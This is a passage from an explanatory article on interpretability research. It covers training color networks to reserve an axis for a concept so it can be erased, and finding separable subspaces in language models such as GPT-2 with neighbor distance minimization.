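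This deletion removes positive and negative values of the first coordinate alike. After rescaling to unit length, two colors at (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) both become (0, 1, 0, 0), so the decoder can no longer distinguish them. Pure red has almost nothing outside the first coordinate, and rescaling that small remainder sends it in a more or less arbitrary direction. If the result were a random color, the expected error would be 1/3.

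The table shows how much each intervention increased the error.

| Network | Intervention | Red | Cyan | Lime and purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction only | Suppression | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attraction only | Weight deletion | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| With repulsion | Suppression | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With repulsion | Weight deletion | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When training used only attraction terms, deleting the axis damaged cyan as much as red, because training had put red at one end of the axis but had not kept cyan off the other. With repelling terms added, weight deletion removed red without measurable harm to the other colors in the table.

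The two networks also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't show what repulsion achieves by itself. The first has four coordinates and one hidden layer on each side of the activation, while the second has five coordinates and two such layers. In the project's notebooks, *Experiment 2.8* proposed pushing colors away from the point opposite red. *Experiment 2.9* added a dimension and more layers, on the theory that the network needed more freedom to satisfy the repelling terms. *Experiment 2.10* reports that this version deleted red without deleting cyan, but it also used a term that drew dull colors toward the last three dimensions. The published network doesn't use that term.

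Counting dimensions suggests why the fifth coordinate was needed. Colors vary in three independent ways. A vector with four coordinates and a fixed length of 1 also varies in three ways, so the first network has just enough dimensions. Reserving one axis for red would leave the other colors three coordinates, which vary in only two ways once the length is fixed. With a fifth coordinate, the other colors have four, which is enough. Reserving an axis for one concept therefore uses up a dimension, and a network that already has more features than dimensions would have to fit its other features into one fewer.

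Weight deletion was also less reliable than suppression. The table shows the most selective network from 60 runs, in which the cube of similarity to red explained 98 percent of the variation in error. The average across runs was 86 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Fraser and Wielopolski derived the squared relationship for suppression in advance, but they have only a tentative explanation for the cubic relationship.

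Even weight deletion may leave a trace of red. Suppose the encoder's output for red is (5, 0.1, 0, 0) before scaling. After the deletion it is (0, 0.1, 0, 0), which the network scales to (0, 1, 0, 0). The final activation looks normal, but its length before scaling is only 0.1. Fraser and Wielopolski warn that unusually small values before scaling could reveal which inputs the deletion affected, and they don't know whether an attacker could use those values to recover the concept.

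### Colors that need more than one axis

In a separate experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski drew vivid colors toward a plane instead of a single direction by penalizing the squares of their coordinates outside the plane. The hues formed a circle within the plane, and black, gray and white lay outside it.

Removing the plane removed hue but kept brightness. Suppression raised the error on red, lime, cyan and purple by 0.14 to 0.26, and weight deletion raised it by 0.16 to 0.33. The error on black, gray and white did not change. Suppression here was an ordinary projection, so it affected cyan as well as red, as intended.

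### From colors to language models

All the published results come from these color networks, which reserve space for red, for vivid colors or for both. Color is an unusually easy test because the right labels and the similarity between any two examples are known. Fraser and Wielopolski expect language concepts to need more labels. They also expect the competing terms to make training harder as more concepts are reserved. They plan to try the method next on color mixing in a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models.

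A concept may have a different direction in each layer of a transformer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared the directions of 17 concepts in 29 trained models at the start and end of the layers where each concept takes shape. The average cosine was 0.285, and in 15.4 percent of cases it was below 0.1. Estimation error can't explain these low values, because two independent estimates at the same layer had a cosine of 0.970.

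These models weren't trained to keep a concept in place, so the result doesn't rule out a fixed axis. But reserving an axis at one layer might have little effect on other layers. Transformers also have connections that carry information around a layer's computations, and the concept might bypass the reserved axis through them.

### Searching for separate subspaces after training

Reserving an axis requires choosing the concept before training. In an existing model, one can instead look for subspaces that are already separate. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) introduces neighbor distance minimization, a method for finding such subspaces without concept labels.

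They assume that features that never occur together share a subspace, because overlap between them does little harm. For example, the previous word in a sentence can be "the" or "under" but not both. Features from different groups, such as the previous word and the topic, often occur together, so the network should put the groups at right angles to each other.

Huang and Hahn confirmed this in a network that compresses 40 features into 12 numbers. They divided the features into two groups of 20 and allowed at most one feature per group to be active at a time. After training, features overlapped within each group but were orthogonal to all features in the other group.

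The separation weakened when each group was inactive 75 percent of the time, because the two groups then rarely interfered with each other. It also broke down when four groups had to share only 10 dimensions, and two of them overlapped. Real data can violate the assumption too. In networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia passages, words that often occurred together had overlapping directions.

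### A rotation that brings neighbors closer

The method looks for a rotation of the activation space after which blocks of coordinates correspond to groups of features. It has four steps:

1. Rotate all the activations and divide their coordinates into small blocks of equal size.
2. Within each block, find every activation's nearest neighbor among a large sample of other activations.
3. Adjust the rotation to reduce the average distance to these neighbors, and repeat.
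4. At intervals, estimate how much information each pair of blocks shares, and merge pairs that share too much. Stop when no pair exceeds the threshold.

To see why short distances indicate a good division, suppose one group of three features lies in the horizontal plane and another group lies along the vertical axis, with only one feature per group active at a time. Projected onto the horizontal plane, the activations lie on three lines. But a block that combines one horizontal coordinate with the vertical one mixes the two groups, and the activations spread over an area.

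Points on a line have much closer neighbors than points spread over an area. With 10,000 random points, the average distance to the nearest neighbor is about 0.00005 on a line of length 1 and about 0.005 in a square with sides of 1. A rotation that mixes groups therefore increases nearest-neighbor distances.

Another justification doesn't require features to exclude one another. The dependence among blocks can be measured by their total correlation:

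total correlation = sum of the blocks' entropies − entropy of the whole activation

Rotation doesn't change the second term. Shorter distances between neighbors generally mean lower entropy within a block, so shortening them makes the blocks less dependent on one another. The link is approximate because the standard entropy estimate uses the logarithm of the distance, while Huang and Hahn minimize the distance itself. They also tried the logarithm, but it didn't help.

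On the network with 40 features, the method found two blocks of six dimensions, one for each group. It also came close to the correct division in three other test networks, with up to 400 features. In the two largest networks, the rotation sometimes stopped improving before it had fully separated the groups.

### Blocks in language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Huang and Hahn tested the method on GPT-2 Small, where earlier research had traced how the model solves certain tasks. In one task, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In another, it must complete a sentence about a war that began in 1732 by supplying a later year.

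They ran the model on an original and an altered sentence, copied one block from the altered run into the original run, and measured the effect on the answer. If a block carries the relevant information, copying it should have a large effect, and copying any other block should have a small one. In the year task, copying one 64-dimensional block lowered the probability of valid years by 29.7 percentage points, while copying the next most influential block lowered it by 5.4.

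They summarized five such tests with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all blocks have equal effects and close to 1 when one block has all the effect. They calculated it from the raw effects and again after adjusting for each block's size and variance.

| Method of dividing the space | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Principal components (better of two orders) | 0.38 |
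| Clusters of sparse autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| Neighbor distance minimization | 0.71 |

Huang and Hahn consider any score above 0.6 satisfactory. Their score is somewhat inflated because they chose the best of 24 settings using the same tests, and the others scored as low as 0.52. They also chose the best setting for the sparse autoencoder clusters. In a test of where the model stores the name of the person who gives the drink, the unadjusted score was only 0.50, so the name's effect was spread over several blocks.

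Huang and Hahn then examined what each block contains by finding other inputs with similar activations in that block. After GPT-2's fifth layer, the method had divided the 768 dimensions into 11 blocks. One held mainly the previous token, another the position in the text and a third the topic. A fourth responded to repetition. Five blocks, totaling 512 dimensions, held slightly different information about the most recent tokens. They couldn't interpret the remaining two blocks.

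The overlap between those five blocks matters for erasure because deleting one could leave much the same information in another. The researchers copied blocks from other inputs, which shows that the model uses them, but they didn't delete any blocks and train probes on the remainder, so leakage and interference are unknown.

In two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, they looked for blocks that separate what a model learned in training from what is in its prompt. The prompts falsely stated that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then had the model complete a second sentence about his prize. Qwen repeated the false answer about 60 percent of the time.

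Replacing the name with an invented one in both sentences stops the model from using its memory but still lets it copy the answer. Replacing the name only in the first sentence interferes with copying but not with memory. In Qwen, inserting one 256-dimensional block from the first kind of altered prompt made the model give the false answer every time, while inserting the same block from the second kind had no effect. A 64-dimensional block affected copying but not memory. With the simpler ways of dividing the space, blocks that affected one process tended to affect the other.

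Huang and Hahn caution that these blocks may contain information the two processes need, such as the person's name or the fact that the name has appeared before, rather than the remembered or copied answer itself.

### Training compared with search

A search can only find separations that already exist, while training can create them, for example by moving cyan off red's axis or adding a dimension. But a search works on a finished model, and someone studying many concepts doesn't have to choose them all in advance.

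Neighbor distance minimization also defines separation by statistical independence, so it may fail to separate correlated concepts. Huang and Hahn expect it to put a city's country and continent in the same block, because the country largely determines the continent. Gender and profession could also share a block because they are correlated, even if a network gave them orthogonal directions.

The blocks are also large. In GPT-2, each started with 32 dimensions and could only grow, although a concept with two values may need just one. Huang and Hahn suggest that models probably store variables such as sentiment in much smaller subspaces. Deleting a whole block to remove sentiment would therefore risk removing other information too.

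Fraser and Wielopolski suggest confining a concept to a few chosen dimensions during training without fixing its direction within them. A later search for that direction would then have to examine only those dimensions.
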